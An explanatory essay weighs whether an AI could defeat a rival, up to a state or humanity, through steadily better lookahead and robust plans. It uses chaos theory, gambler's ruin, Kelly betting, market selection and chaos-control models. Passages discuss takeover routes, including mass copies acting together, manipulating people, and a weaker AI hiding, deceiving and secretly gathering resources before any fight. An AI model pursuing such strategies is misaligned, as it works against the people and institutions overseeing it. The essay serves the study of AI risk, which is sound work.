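# Whether an AI could defeat a rival through steadily better lookahead and sturdier plans rather than strategic brilliance

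## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how an AI system could defeat a rival, whether that rival is a person, a company, a state, humanity as a whole or another AI. One answer, the *steady-advantage argument*, is that an AI could win through better lookahead and sturdier plans, without brilliance and without being able to predict chaotic events. The AI would see slightly further ahead than its rival and choose plans that survive surprises, and it would keep doing this until the gains added up. The argument is largely a reply to the objection that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to give much control over it.

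Suppose two firms sell umbrellas in the same city, and neither can find out whether it will rain next month. The first buys its stock for the whole season in March, based on a long-range forecast. The second orders every Monday for the next two weeks, after working through what would happen if they turned out wet or dry. It also keeps a spare supplier and enough cash to survive a drought. Over the long run, the second firm takes customers from the first in 52 weeks out of 100 and loses customers to it in the other 48, often because the first firm's bet on the weather happens to be right. The difference is too small to notice in a single week. According to the steady-advantage argument, an advantage like this can be enough to defeat a rival over time, even without a better forecast of the rain.

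That example illustrates most of the terms the debate needs. Each week is a *round*, meaning one decision or encounter after which both sides can act again. The second firm's *edge* is its chance of gaining in a single round minus its rival's, here 4 percentage points. *Lookahead* is working out the likely consequences of possible actions before choosing one. A *robust plan* still succeeds across a wide range of events its maker cannot predict, and the spare supplier and the cash make the second firm's plan robust. *Replanning* is acting for a short time, observing the result and planning again from the new state, as the firm does on Mondays.

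A firm can have lookahead without robustness, or robustness without lookahead. It might plan far ahead but settle on a plan that works only if June is wet, or plan only as far as Friday but hold enough cash to survive almost anything. Replanning partly makes up for a lack of either, since a firm that corrects its plan every week doesn't need to predict the month as accurately.

### What counts as winning

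The gains have to add up to *dominance*, a lead so large that the rival can no longer stop the leader from getting its way. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls it a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace gives his definition as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) narrows this to having effective countermeasures against every move the opponents could make.

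Dominance is the same idea scaled to the rival in question. The umbrella firm has it once the other firm can no longer stop it from setting prices in the city. Dominance over a nuclear-armed state requires far more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper sceptical that a lead in AI would turn into a decisive advantage, suggests that it may take a swift lead large enough to undermine the state's nuclear deterrent. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) The paper names new kinds of weapons and much better strategic decision-making as possible sources of such a lead. The steady-advantage argument relies on better decision-making, but a few percentage points a week is much slower and smaller than the improvement the paper describes.

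Whether a slow route can lead to dominance is therefore an open question. Grace notes that a leading AI project could open a large gap either through an abrupt jump in capability or by growing consistently faster than the others for a time. The steady-advantage argument concerns the second case. In a guest contribution to the same notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a small group would gain such a lead. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and argues that new technologies normally spread before any small group can pull that far ahead. His objection applies most strongly to slow routes, because they give rivals years to copy the leader's advantage.

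### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In mathematics, *chaos* is behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so that detailed forecasts fail after a finite time. A system can be chaotic even if it follows exact, known rules with no randomness. Weather is the usual example. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson report that large simulations of the atmosphere do well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the historical climate of the place. The *prediction horizon* is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline of that kind.

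*Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* gives the standard estimate of how long a forecast stays good:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\left(\frac{\Delta}{\delta}\right)$$

Here T is the time for which the forecast is reliable, δ is the error in measuring the starting state, and Δ is the largest error the forecaster can put up with. The symbol λ stands for the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows in one step from exponential growth. After a time t, an initial error δ has become roughly δ multiplied by e^(λt), and T is the moment when that product reaches Δ. If Δ is about as large as the typical error of the baseline, T is roughly the prediction horizon. (Only roughly, because errors stop growing exponentially once they are large. *Predictability*, a review of the subject, deals with this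 by letting the growth rate depend on the size of the error.)

Heninger calculates how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a pinball bouncing among three round bumpers on a frictionless table. Each bumper has a radius R of 2 cm and is separated from the next by a gap L of 5 cm. If the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance d, the ball hits the curved bumper at a slightly different spot and leaves at an angle that is off by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next bumper, it is off to the side by at least 2Ld/R. Since 2L/R is 5, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

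That makes λ equal to ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and who can tolerate an error of 2 cm, can predict ln(200)/ln(5) = 3.3 bounces ahead. If the measurement were a million times more precise, with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, the horizon would be 11.9 bounces. A millionfold improvement adds ln(1,000,000)/ln(5), or about 8.6 bounces, whatever the starting precision. Quantum uncertainty prevents much greater precision than the width of an atom, so Heninger puts the limit at about 12 bounces for any intelligence.

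Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount to the horizon, 1.4 bounces on this table, however hard the improvement was to get. In some systems the gains may shrink. Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that for the equations of fluid flow there seems to be a fixed horizon, no matter how small the initial uncertainty. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so each gain in precision adds less time than the one before, and the added times sum to a finite total.

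Halving the growth rate λ doubles the horizon. A planner usually cannot change how fast errors grow in the weather or on a pinball table, but it can often choose which parts of the world its plan depends on, much as good pinball players keep the ball away from the bumpers. Measuring ten times more accurately adds a fixed few steps to the horizon, while choosing a plan whose errors grow more slowly multiplies it. This is the main reason the steady-advantage argument emphasizes the choice of plan so heavily.

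The formula rules out a superior AI that foresees in detail what a chaotic world will do next year. The steady-advantage argument doesn't require such an AI, but its supporters should still find the formula a little uncomfortable. In a strongly chaotic setting, even an enormous effort may let an AI see only slightly further ahead, so the argument holds there only if that small gain is enough to defeat a rival.

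### Invention, numbers and odd-looking moves

At least three other accounts of how an AI might win compete with steady advantage. The best known is invention, in which a superintelligent AI designs a technology that nobody can counter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI takeover, usually illustrates it with nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules. Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" belongs here too. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, summarises the list as including research into better AI, hacking, the manipulation of people, and weapons that are cheap and quick to build yet strong enough to overpower human armies. If an AI can invent such things, the contest can end in one step, and an edge of a few percentage points on ordinary decisions hardly matters.

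Karnofsky himself thinks the danger doesn't depend on any of that. He assumes AIs of merely human ability and counts them. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. (His figures assume that such a system arrives around 2036, and a later date would make them larger.)

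The argument from numbers is weakest on coordination. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs act together against humanity and leaves why they would do so for discussion elsewhere. Grace points out that many different owners may control copies of a very capable AI, in which case the copies' combined ability gives no single party a strategic advantage, as has been the case with most technologies.

Christopher King (2023), in *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, rejects the nanotechnology story for a different reason. If tiny robots were a way to take over the world, he argues, some group of people would already be trying to build them, and a plan that used DNA as a stepping stone would soon run into regulators. He draws instead on chess, where computers valued the pieces much as people had since the 18th century, discovered no new openings and played ugly moves, but still won. So he expects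 an AI's winning plan to look dumb. In his example, someone gets a phone call offering free mayonnaise and by the next day has joined a mayonnaise cult and is breaking into a military armoury in Mexico. People could attempt such schemes but don't, because they seem stupid and most of them are, whereas the AI would have the advantage of knowing which ones work.

A reader replying to King's post explained the chess better. Old engines played ugly moves because they were limited, the reader wrote, and won because people could not out-calculate them. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained through self-play, plays beautiful games. On this reading, the lesson for AI takeover, if there is one, is that unremarkable strategies can succeed through vastly superhuman execution, which is very nearly the steady-advantage argument. Moves can also look odd because the calculation behind them runs further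 than a person can follow. Another reader mentioned endgame tablebases, databases of perfect play for positions with few pieces left, which contain a forced win lasting 262 moves.

The mayonnaise plan has a further problem, which the horizon formula helps to explain. The plan depends on many manipulated people, so any accident in their lives could disrupt it. A third reader raised this objection and predicted that an AI would choose non-chaotic plans over chaotic ones. Another reader agreed but asked whether such plans exist "even in theory". They do for modest goals, as the umbrella firm's spare supplier shows, but it remains an open question whether they exist for a goal as large as defeating a state.

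An AI could win in several of these ways at once. Millions of copies could supply the extra lookahead, and years of slightly better research could end in an invention. But each account depends on different facts. Winning by invention requires a decisive technology to exist and be within reach. Winning by numbers requires the copies to act together and survive attempts to shut them down. Winning by odd-looking moves requires people to react predictably to very strange prompts. Winning by steady advantage requires the edge to persist from round to round and the gains to accumulate, which is in some ways easier to test than the other requirements.

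### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Anyone who claims that an AI would win can expect to be asked how. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares answer with the example of a chess program in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book. A person playing Stockfish 17 can't predict its moves, since that would take someone at least as good at chess as Stockfish, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares think that as AIs acting in the real world get smarter, their actions likewise become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

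The logic is sound, and it means supporters of the steady-advantage argument don't have to supply a list of moves. But it assumes that somebody already knows which side is stronger. In chess, people know this from *Elo ratings*, which measure playing strength using a long record of past games. The difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score. Counting a draw as half a win, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and a player rated 400 points above should score about 91%. No such record exists for an AI against a government, so much of the argument about that contest is over whether the AI is the stronger player.

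In chess, a stronger player can also give *odds*, which means starting without some of their pieces. A large enough handicap makes the weaker player the favorite. An AI that starts with no money, territory or soldiers has a similar handicap.

### Where the sides part

Supporters and critics of the steady-advantage argument agree on a fair amount. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* grants that chaos limits what a superintelligent AI could do. Heninger and Johnson, arguing the other side, grant that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to exceed human ability. The two sides disagree on four questions.

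- **Do small edges add up?** In the umbrella trade they plausibly do, because a customer won this week may come back next week. In other contests each round starts afresh, or one bad loss ends everything. The answer turns on how gains carry over and on how many rounds there are.

- **Does planning need prediction?** Heninger and Johnson hold that intelligence becomes much less useful where it cannot deliver better predictions to plan with. One of their readers replied that a capable system, if someone asked it to solve a problem, would come up with plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. Both could be right about different problems, and the disagreement is about which kind of problem a contest for power is.

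- **How far ahead does foresight pay?** Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage in long-term strategy, because past some horizon the most sophisticated forecast does no better than a rule of thumb. The research group AI Impacts sees something in this but wants "time horizon" to reflect how chaotic a domain is, which fits the formula, where a long T is no obstacle if λ is small. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* takes a different line: an AI with no edge at long range would simply make short-term plans where it did have one, such as breaking into computer networks. If that is right, showing that ten-year plans are hopeless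 doesn't settle much.

- **What can the rival do about it?** Rain does not respond to the umbrella firm's orders, but a competitor does. Barak and Edelman stress that people will have AI tools of their own. *Against racing to AGI* adds that competitors may catch up by stealing a leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. A rival may not even need to match the AI's intelligence. As a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* observed, a defender who checks and corrects often can cancel out a cleverer opponent's intervention with much less intelligence, unless the intervention reliably disables the defender.

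## How small advantages add up to victory

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes games that the blogger titotal played against a chess engine that started with fewer pieces, to find out how much extra material makes up for a lack of skill. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that Go would show the effect of skill better. He predicted that a head start would help the weaker player less in Go than in chess, because Go has a larger board and longer games. The stronger player has the time and space to recover, "slightly superior move by slightly superior move", and can exploit every error until the gains add up to certain victory. He added that Go is more like the real world than chess is in this respect.

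A longer game helps the stronger player by adding rounds, while a larger board offers more choices in each round, which leaves more room for one player to choose better than the other. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a reader illustrated the second effect with tic-tac-toe, which has so few positions that skill soon stops helping and anyone can draw against the best AI in the world. Another reader put real life at the opposite extreme, so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence is "probably decisive". A sceptic replied that under so much uncertainty such an advantage matters only "on average over a very long time", and might not matter in one limited contest such as a struggle for world domination. Three simple models show roughly how long that is.

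A steady advantage can look like bad luck to the loser. In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), an amateur, Mr. Humman, loses to a visiting chess master and blames luck, saying he could not have foreseen the line of play that cost him his last rook. The master tells him that he lacks foresight and builds positions that look strong now, with no sense of where the board will be five or fifteen moves later. Another character describes the gap between two players as the sum of many small differences, one for each position in which the stronger player is a little more likely to find a good move.

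*As if chess moves could ever have* (2025), a reply that continues the story with the same characters, asks what makes one move better than another. The objection is fair, because a move's value depends on how the player follows it up, so moves don't have fixed values that can be added together. The models below avoid this problem by counting rounds won instead of grading moves, but they have to treat each round as independent of the others.

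### Winning most of the rounds

Suppose the umbrella firm has a 52% chance of winning each week, independently of the other weeks. Its chance of winning most of the weeks is then about 66% over 101 weeks and 90% over 1,001. Over 10,001 weeks, its chance of failing to win most of them is about 3 in 100,000.

The reason is that the expected lead grows faster than luck does. After n rounds the favourite expects to be ahead by its edge multiplied by n, while the typical swing from luck is only about √n. After 101 rounds that means an expected lead of 4 against a swing of 10, and luck often wins. After 1,001 rounds the expected lead is 40 and the swing about 32. The ratio of the two is

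$$z = \text{edge} \times \sqrt{n}$$

and the chance that the favourite is ahead is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Because of the square root, halving the edge means that the favourite needs four times as many rounds to be equally sure of winning. A firm that won 51 weeks in 100 would need about 4,100 weeks to reach 90%.

For a business that decides once a week, 1,001 rounds take 19 years. An AI that made comparable decisions every hour would finish them in six weeks. One reader of titotal's experiment pointed out that this benefit of speed doesn't show up in chess, because the engine has to wait for its opponent. In real life, the reader added, a fast AI could make 1,000 moves for each human one. But the extra moves help only if each is a new contest, which isn't the case for a shop that orders umbrellas every hour but doesn't get customers that often.

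A firm can also win most weeks without dominating its rival. One that has won 520 weeks and lost 481 still has a healthy competitor.

### Playing until one side is broke

The problem known as gambler's ruin comes closer to dominance, because it ends with one side unable to continue. *Notes on the Gamber’s Ruin Problem* (2018) sets it up as a game between two players who may start with different amounts of money. The loser of each round pays the winner one dollar, and they play until one of them has nothing left. Suppose the favourite starts with i of the N dollars on the table, wins each round with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p. Its chance of ending up with everything, which Sigman (2009) derives in his lecture notes, is

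$$P_i = \frac{1-(q/p)^i}{1-(q/p)^N}$$

or simply i/N if the game is fair. The derivation starts from what happens in the first round. The favourite either moves up a dollar or moves down one, so P_i = p·P_{i+1} + q·P_{i−1}. Rearranging this shows that each extra dollar raises the chance of winning by only q/p times as much as the dollar before it did. Adding up these shrinking steps, with P_0 = 0 and P_N = 1 at the two ends, gives the formula. It follows that the first few dollars are worth the most.

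Suppose two sides hold 100 units between them, and the loser of each round gives one unit to the winner until one side has them all. A side with a 51% chance of winning each round wins the contest 88% of the time if it starts with half the units. If it starts with only 5, it wins 18% of the time, compared with 5% if each round were even. It needs 17 units to have an even chance of winning the contest. An edge of two percentage points is therefore a poor basis for an open fight if an AI begins with few resources. With a 60% chance of winning each round, however, 5 units are enough to win 87% of the time.

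The favourite can also improve its chances by playing for smaller stakes. If it has p = 0.51 and holds 50 units out of 1,000, it still has 5% of the total, but it can absorb ten times as many losses and wins 86% of the time. A robust plan helps in the same way, by letting a player survive more losses. However, the game now lasts about 40,000 rounds on average, compared with about 670 before. At one round a week, that is nearly 800 years. The rival, facing a better but poorer opponent, should instead try to force a few large confrontations early on.

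One of titotal's readers reached a similar conclusion without the formula. The reader argued that a side that is smarter but has fewer resources would probably look for allies, deceive, hide and gather resources in secret, so stories in which a weak AI goes straight to war with humanity have it choose a worse strategy than a person would. In the model, the AI would avoid playing for survival until it had many more than 5 units.

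### Reinvesting the gains

So far the stakes have stayed the same however rich the favourite becomes, but an advantage adds up much faster when the stakes grow with the favourite's wealth. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online explainer, describes a gambler with $100 who can bet 300 times, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking $1 on each toss earns $60 in total on average. Staking a fifth of the gambler's current money on each toss turns the $100 into about $42,000 in a typical run.

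That fraction comes from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, who studied a gambler receiving tips over an unreliable communication line. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his money on each bet at even odds, a win multiplies his money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The average growth per round, measured in doublings, is

$$g(f) = p\,\log_2(1+f) + q\,\log_2(1-f)$$

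This is largest when f equals p − q, which is exactly the edge. Putting that value back into the formula gives

$$g = 1 + p\,\log_2 p + q\,\log_2 q = 1 - H(p)$$

where H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure in bits of how uncertain it is. With p = 0.52 the gambler's money grows by 0.00115 bits a round and doubles in about 870 rounds. With p = 0.60 it doubles in about 34. The edge is five times larger and the growth 25 times faster, so the square law from the first model holds here too. The table compares the three models, using a 5% starting share for gambler's ruin.

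| Chance of winning a round | Edge (points) | Rounds for a 90% chance of a majority | Chance of winning everything from 5 of 100 units | Rounds to double, with reinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2 | about 4,100 | 18% | about 3,500 |
| 0.52 | 4 | about 1,000 | 33% | about 870 |
| 0.55 | 10 | about 160 | 63% | about 140 |
| 0.60 | 20 | about 40 | 87% | about 34 |

Kelly's formula punishes greed severely. A gambler with p = 0.60 who stakes 40% of his money each time, twice the best fraction, slowly goes broke, even though each bet is profitable on average. Overconfidence does the same damage. If the true probability is 0.52 but the gambler believes it is 0.60 and stakes a fifth, his money halves about every 56 rounds. He really does have an edge, and he loses nearly everything because he misjudges its size. (Mr. Humman, who gives himself a 40% chance against the master, turns down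 a bet at three to one. Kelly's rule would have told him to stake a fifth of everything he had.)

None of the three models requires predicting any single outcome. A favourite with p = 0.52 loses an average of 48 rounds in every 100 and can't predict which. Its overall success depends only on how often it wins and how much it risks each time. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* can therefore accept the limits that chaos sets and still conclude that an AI could outsmart humanity and take over.

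But the models assume that one side has an edge. In Kelly's version, the best possible growth rate equals the rate at which the gambler receives information about the results. If his tips are no better than a coin toss, H(p) is 1 and his money doesn't grow. The numbers in the table are therefore consistent with the view that intelligence gives no edge in a chaotic contest, not even a small one.

### When better forecasters end up with everything

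Kelly's gambler bets at odds fixed by someone else. In a market, the odds shift as the winners grow richer, because their money moves prices, so it isn't obvious that the better forecaster still comes out on top. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that the answer depends on whether markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible event. If they are, and the total supply of goods stays within bounds, who survives depends only on how accurate the traders' beliefs are and how patient they are, not on their attitude to risk. Among equally patient traders, those with correct beliefs end up with everything.

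Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, use an example to show how small advantages add up. Each day it either rains or is sunny, with fixed probabilities. Every trader saves the same share of her wealth and divides it between a rain asset and a sun asset according to how likely she thinks rain and sun are. When it rains, a trader who thought rain likelier gains on one who thought it less likely, in proportion to the probabilities they gave it. Over time, the trader whose probabilities are closest to the true ones ends up with all the wealth, even if nobody's are exactly right.

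Suppose it rains on 60% of days. If one trader knows this and her rival believes the chance is 50%, her wealth relative to the rival's doubles in about 34 days, the same figure as for Kelly's gambler. If the rival believes 58%, doubling takes about 840 days. The time depends on the gap between their forecasts, so a rival who forecasts almost as well can make the contest very long.

Even a difference in learning speed eventually decides which trader survives. If two traders both learn the truth from experience, but one has more unknown quantities to estimate, that trader learns more slowly and eventually disappears from the market. With one extra unknown, though, the faster learner's relative wealth grows only with the square root of time, far slower than exponential growth.

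A more patient trader can outlast a more accurate one. Blume and Easley's survival index is the logarithm of a trader's discount factor, which measures how much she values the future, minus the distance of her beliefs from the truth. In the rain example, a trader who wrongly puts the chance of rain at 50% but saves 98% of her wealth each day will drive out one who correctly puts it at 60% but saves 95%.

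Without complete markets, the result can fail even for equally patient traders. Blume and Easley construct a case in which two traders buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, and the other believes it will triple their money. The optimist saves more because he expects more, and by the tenth period the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 2.5%. She is acting sensibly by her own standards, but the market has no asset that would let her bet against him. The example is contrived, as Blume and Easley admit, but it shows how a trader with wrong beliefs can win by saving more.

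Blume and Easley (2010) add in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* that the result can also fail when total consumption grows too quickly or when patience and beliefs are correlated. Massari finds that in a market with very many small traders, selection sometimes works against those with correct beliefs.

Market incompleteness is the failure that matters most for the steady-advantage argument, because a contest for power offers few ways to bet against a rival's mistakes. A government that correctly judges another country's industrial policy to be foolish usually can't place a bet that pays out in that country's factories when the policy fails. An AI with better beliefs would need some way to turn them into resources, and it could still lose to a rival that was wrong about more things but invested more.

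### Federer's 54 percent

Tennis, which has good records of both points and matches, shows how small advantages add up. Federer (2024), in *Roger Federer Holds Court at Dartmouth Commencement*, told graduates that he had won almost 80% of his 1,526 singles matches but only 54% of the points. A column quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Roger Federer's Dartmouth Graduation Speech* (2024) checked the 54% figure against statistics from the ATP, which runs the men's tour, and found it correct.

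If Federer had an independent 54% chance of winning each point, he would win about 60% of games, 76% of sets, 86% of best-of-three matches and 91% of best-of-five matches. These figures ignore the advantage of serving. If he won 70% of points on his own serve and 38% on his opponent's, the match figures would fall by about two percentage points.

The model gets the main effect right, since an edge of eight points in a hundred becomes a large majority of matches. But it predicts more wins than Federer had, probably because points within a match aren't independent. Some opponents are harder than others, and a bad back lasts the whole match. Doubt can also last for whole sets and affect every point in them. Federer says he feels he lost the 2008 Wimbledon final at the first point. Rafael Nadal had beaten him in straight sets at the French Open a few weeks before, and it took Federer until the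 third set to remember that he was the defending champion.

Knockout tournaments make winning harder still. A Grand Slam title takes seven wins in a row, and a player with an 80% chance of winning each match would do that about one time in five.

### What the models assume

For small advantages to add up as they do in these models, five things have to be true.

- There are many rounds. With an edge of four points, the favourite needs about 1,000 of them for a 90% chance of winning the majority, and whether real conflicts offer that many is a separate question.

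- The favourite can reinvest its gains. This is the difference between the gambler's $60 and his $42,000. Money is easy to reinvest, but a won argument or a well-timed announcement may leave nothing to build on.

- It survives its early losses. Being better on average isn't enough for this. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner on firms that maximise expected profit. Such a firm pays so much to its owners that its reserves never rise above a certain level, and from there a long enough run of losses bankrupts it.

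- The edge lasts. Early in Federer's career, an opponent at the Italian Open said that Federer would be the favourite for the first two hours and that he himself would be the favourite after that. Suppose an edge starts at four points and halves every 100 rounds as the rival learns. The total expected lead then never exceeds six rounds, while luck keeps growing. The favourite's chance of being ahead peaks at about 62%, near round 180, and falls to 57% by round 1,001.

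- Shocks are not shared across rounds. The first model depends on good and bad luck cancelling out, which they can't do if the same piece of luck affects every round.

### A shock common to every round

Suppose a coin toss before the first round decides whether the favourite's chance of winning each round is 62% or 42%. The average is still 52%, so its chance in a single round is the same as before. But over 1,001 rounds, the favourite almost certainly wins at 62% and almost certainly loses at 42%, because playing longer averages out all the luck except the coin toss. Its overall chance of winning is therefore about 50%, compared with 90% when the rounds were independent.

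Smaller shocks do less obvious harm. If the common shock typically moves the favourite's chance by five points in either direction (a normal distribution with that standard deviation), no number of rounds can raise its chance of winning the majority above 66%. That is what it would have had after just 101 independent rounds. A standard formula from statistics explains why. If the results of any two rounds have a correlation of ρ, then n rounds carry only as much weight as

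$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A five-point shock corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair of rounds. Yet it makes 1,001 rounds worth about 91, and even an infinite number worth only 100.

A steady advantage is most fragile when the edge is only a few points, as it is in the umbrella trade. A favourite that wins 52% of rounds will still win more than half of them after any common shock of less than two points. Against a five-point shock, its long-run chance of victory is 66%, compared with about 98% for a favourite that wins 60% of rounds.

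For an AI, an obvious source of such a shock is a mistake in how it models its rival. Every decision that relies on the mistake goes slightly wrong in the same direction. Running a million copies doesn't help if they all share the mistake. Replanning can reveal it, but the evidence builds up slowly. An AI that expects to win 52% of rounds needs about 100 rounds to tell with reasonable confidence that it is winning only 42%. If the mistake has lowered the rate only to 50%, just enough to eliminate the AI's edge, it needs about 2,500 rounds.

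## How a plan can succeed without predicting chaos

Small advantages can add up only if one side has them, and critics doubt that intelligence gives an advantage in a chaotic world. Supporters of the steady-advantage argument answer that a planner can often get what it wants from a chaotic system without predicting it, by avoiding the chaos, absorbing its effects or steering it with small corrections. The two sides' most detailed debate on this point is about pinball.

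### The pinball dispute

Heninger calculated that nobody can predict more than about 12 bounces of a pinball between three bumpers, and he concluded that chaos limits skill. Someone who can't predict what will happen, he writes, "cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well". He acknowledges that some people are much better at pinball than others, and explains that professionals avoid the bumpers. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers. In a footnote he calls the result "a pretty boring game", and guesses that designers make some ramps release extra balls to put the chaos back.

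Branwen replied that this concedes the argument, because if experts can keep scoring from the predictable parts of the table, chaos hasn't limited their skill. He said professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue. He also asked why a limit of 12 bounces mattered, since Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion from 120 or 1,200. The calculation is for a ball that nobody touches after the launch, so it is weak evidence about players, who keep hitting the ball.

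Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about planning in general, replying that a capable AI would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Branwen's example is hurricanes. A planner could try to break them up months ahead or steer them later. It could also change tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people build houses on the coast, which doesn't require forecasting any particular hurricane.

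Branwen has the stronger argument about pinball, but it is less clear how far the lesson applies elsewhere. A pinball table has safe, high-scoring ramps because a designer put them there. A contest between an AI and a government may have no such route, and if it does, the government can try to block it. Another reader of Heninger's essay avoided this problem by replying that an AI only needs to beat people, not physics. A player who matched the best human's skill and never got tired or distracted would win nearly every pinball competition, whatever the limit on skill.

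### Speed, accuracy and force

Branwen also claimed that speed of control, quality of prediction and force of intervention can replace one another. Suppose, for example, that a player at Heninger's table could push the ball back on course between bounces, perhaps with an electromagnet, and could measure its position to within a tenth of a millimetre. Errors grow fivefold with each bounce.

If the player corrects the path after every bounce, the ball never strays more than about 0.5 mm, so a very weak magnet is enough. If the player corrects only after every third bounce, the error grows to 12.5 mm, and fixing it takes a push 25 times as large. After a fourth bounce the error would be more than 6 cm, beyond the 2 cm the player can tolerate. A player who could measure to the width of an atom could wait 11 bounces between corrections. The prediction horizon limits how long the player can wait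 before acting again, but it doesn't limit how long the ball can stay in play.

Engineers routinely control chaotic or unstable systems without predicting their long-term behavior. The hot plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds, but control systems hold it in place with fast, fairly simple corrections. A pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot quickly enough, without any measurement. Short-range prediction can also make up for a lack of speed. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes how to control systems that change too quickly for a controller to measure them and respond within one cycle, by calculating each correction one or more cycles in advance.

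If the three are interchangeable, a fast AI might beat a slower rival without seeing any further ahead. That would strengthen the case that AI is dangerous, but it would make lookahead less important than it is in the steady-advantage argument.

### How to control chaos

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion with only small adjustments. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating cycles. Each cycle is unstable, so a system that comes close to one soon drifts away. The method holds the system on whichever cycle the controller chooses.

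1. Record some measurable quantity over time. The controller doesn't need to know the system's equations, because a set of present and past readings can stand in for its full state.
2. Find the cycles that the system sometimes almost repeats, and choose the one that gives the best results.
3. Measure how quickly the system leaves that cycle when it is slightly off it, and how far the cycle moves when the controller slightly changes some setting.
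4. Wait until the system happens to wander close to the chosen cycle.
5. Change the setting just enough for the next pass to land on a path that leads into the cycle. Repeat this on every pass.

The calculation in the last step is simple if we consider only the direction in which errors grow. Suppose the system is a distance u from the cycle, and each pass multiplies that distance by a. The controller changes the setting so that the cycle moves by s. The system is now u − s away from the moved cycle, and after one pass it is a(u − s) away, which puts it at s + a(u − s) measured from the original cycle. For this to be zero, the controller needs

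$$s = \frac{a}{a-1}\,u$$

With a = 5, as on the pinball table, s is 1.25u. The controller moves the cycle slightly past the system, so the instability that was carrying the system away now pushes it back to the right place.

The average wait in step 4 is longer for weaker controllers, which can make only smaller adjustments. Ott and colleagues derive a formula for this wait. In their test case, a standard two-variable model called the Hénon map, the formula implies that making the largest allowed adjustment ten times smaller makes the wait about 15 times longer. Random noise can also knock the system off its cycle, after which it wanders chaotically until it comes close again. In their simulations with noise, the system stayed near the cycle most of the time, with occasional bursts of chaos.

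Later in 1990, other physicists made the method work on a real physical system and could switch it between two cycles at will. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) then reduced the wait by using the system's sensitivity to direct it to a chosen target.

Chaos can therefore help a controller, because small adjustments to a chaotic system can select any of many different cycles, whereas they only slightly change the behaviour of a system with a stable cycle. But the method can only select cycles the system already contains. Someone who controlled a market this way could hold it in a pattern it already comes close to, but would need much larger interventions to make it do anything else.

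### Keeping Lorenz's butterfly on one wing

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested whether a controller with imperfect information could steer a simple model of the atmosphere. The model, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, has three variables. Plotted on a graph, its path loops around two regions that look like a butterfly's wings and switches between them at irregular times. The controller's aim was to keep the path on one wing.

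Miyoshi and Sun ran one copy of the model as "nature". The controller could observe nature only through noisy measurements, once every 8 time steps, where one loop around a wing takes about 75 steps. After each measurement it ran three slightly different forecasts. If any of them switched wings, the controller nudged nature at each of the next seven steps. It worked out the direction of the nudges by comparing a forecast that switched with one that didn't. (Nudges in random directions were ineffective.)

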